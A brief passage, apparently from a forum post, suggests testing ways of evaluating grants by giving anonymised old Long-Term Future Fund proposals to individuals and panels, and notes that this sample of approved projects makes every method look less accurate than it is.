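A test using old applications would produce results sooner, since most projects supported by the Long-Term Future Fund should have finished by now. With EA Funds' permission, an organiser could remove the applicants' names and give the original proposals to individuals and panels, preferably people who don't know the field well enough to recognise the famous ones. Because the fund approved all of these projects, every method would look less accurate than it is, but the comparison between methods would still be fair.
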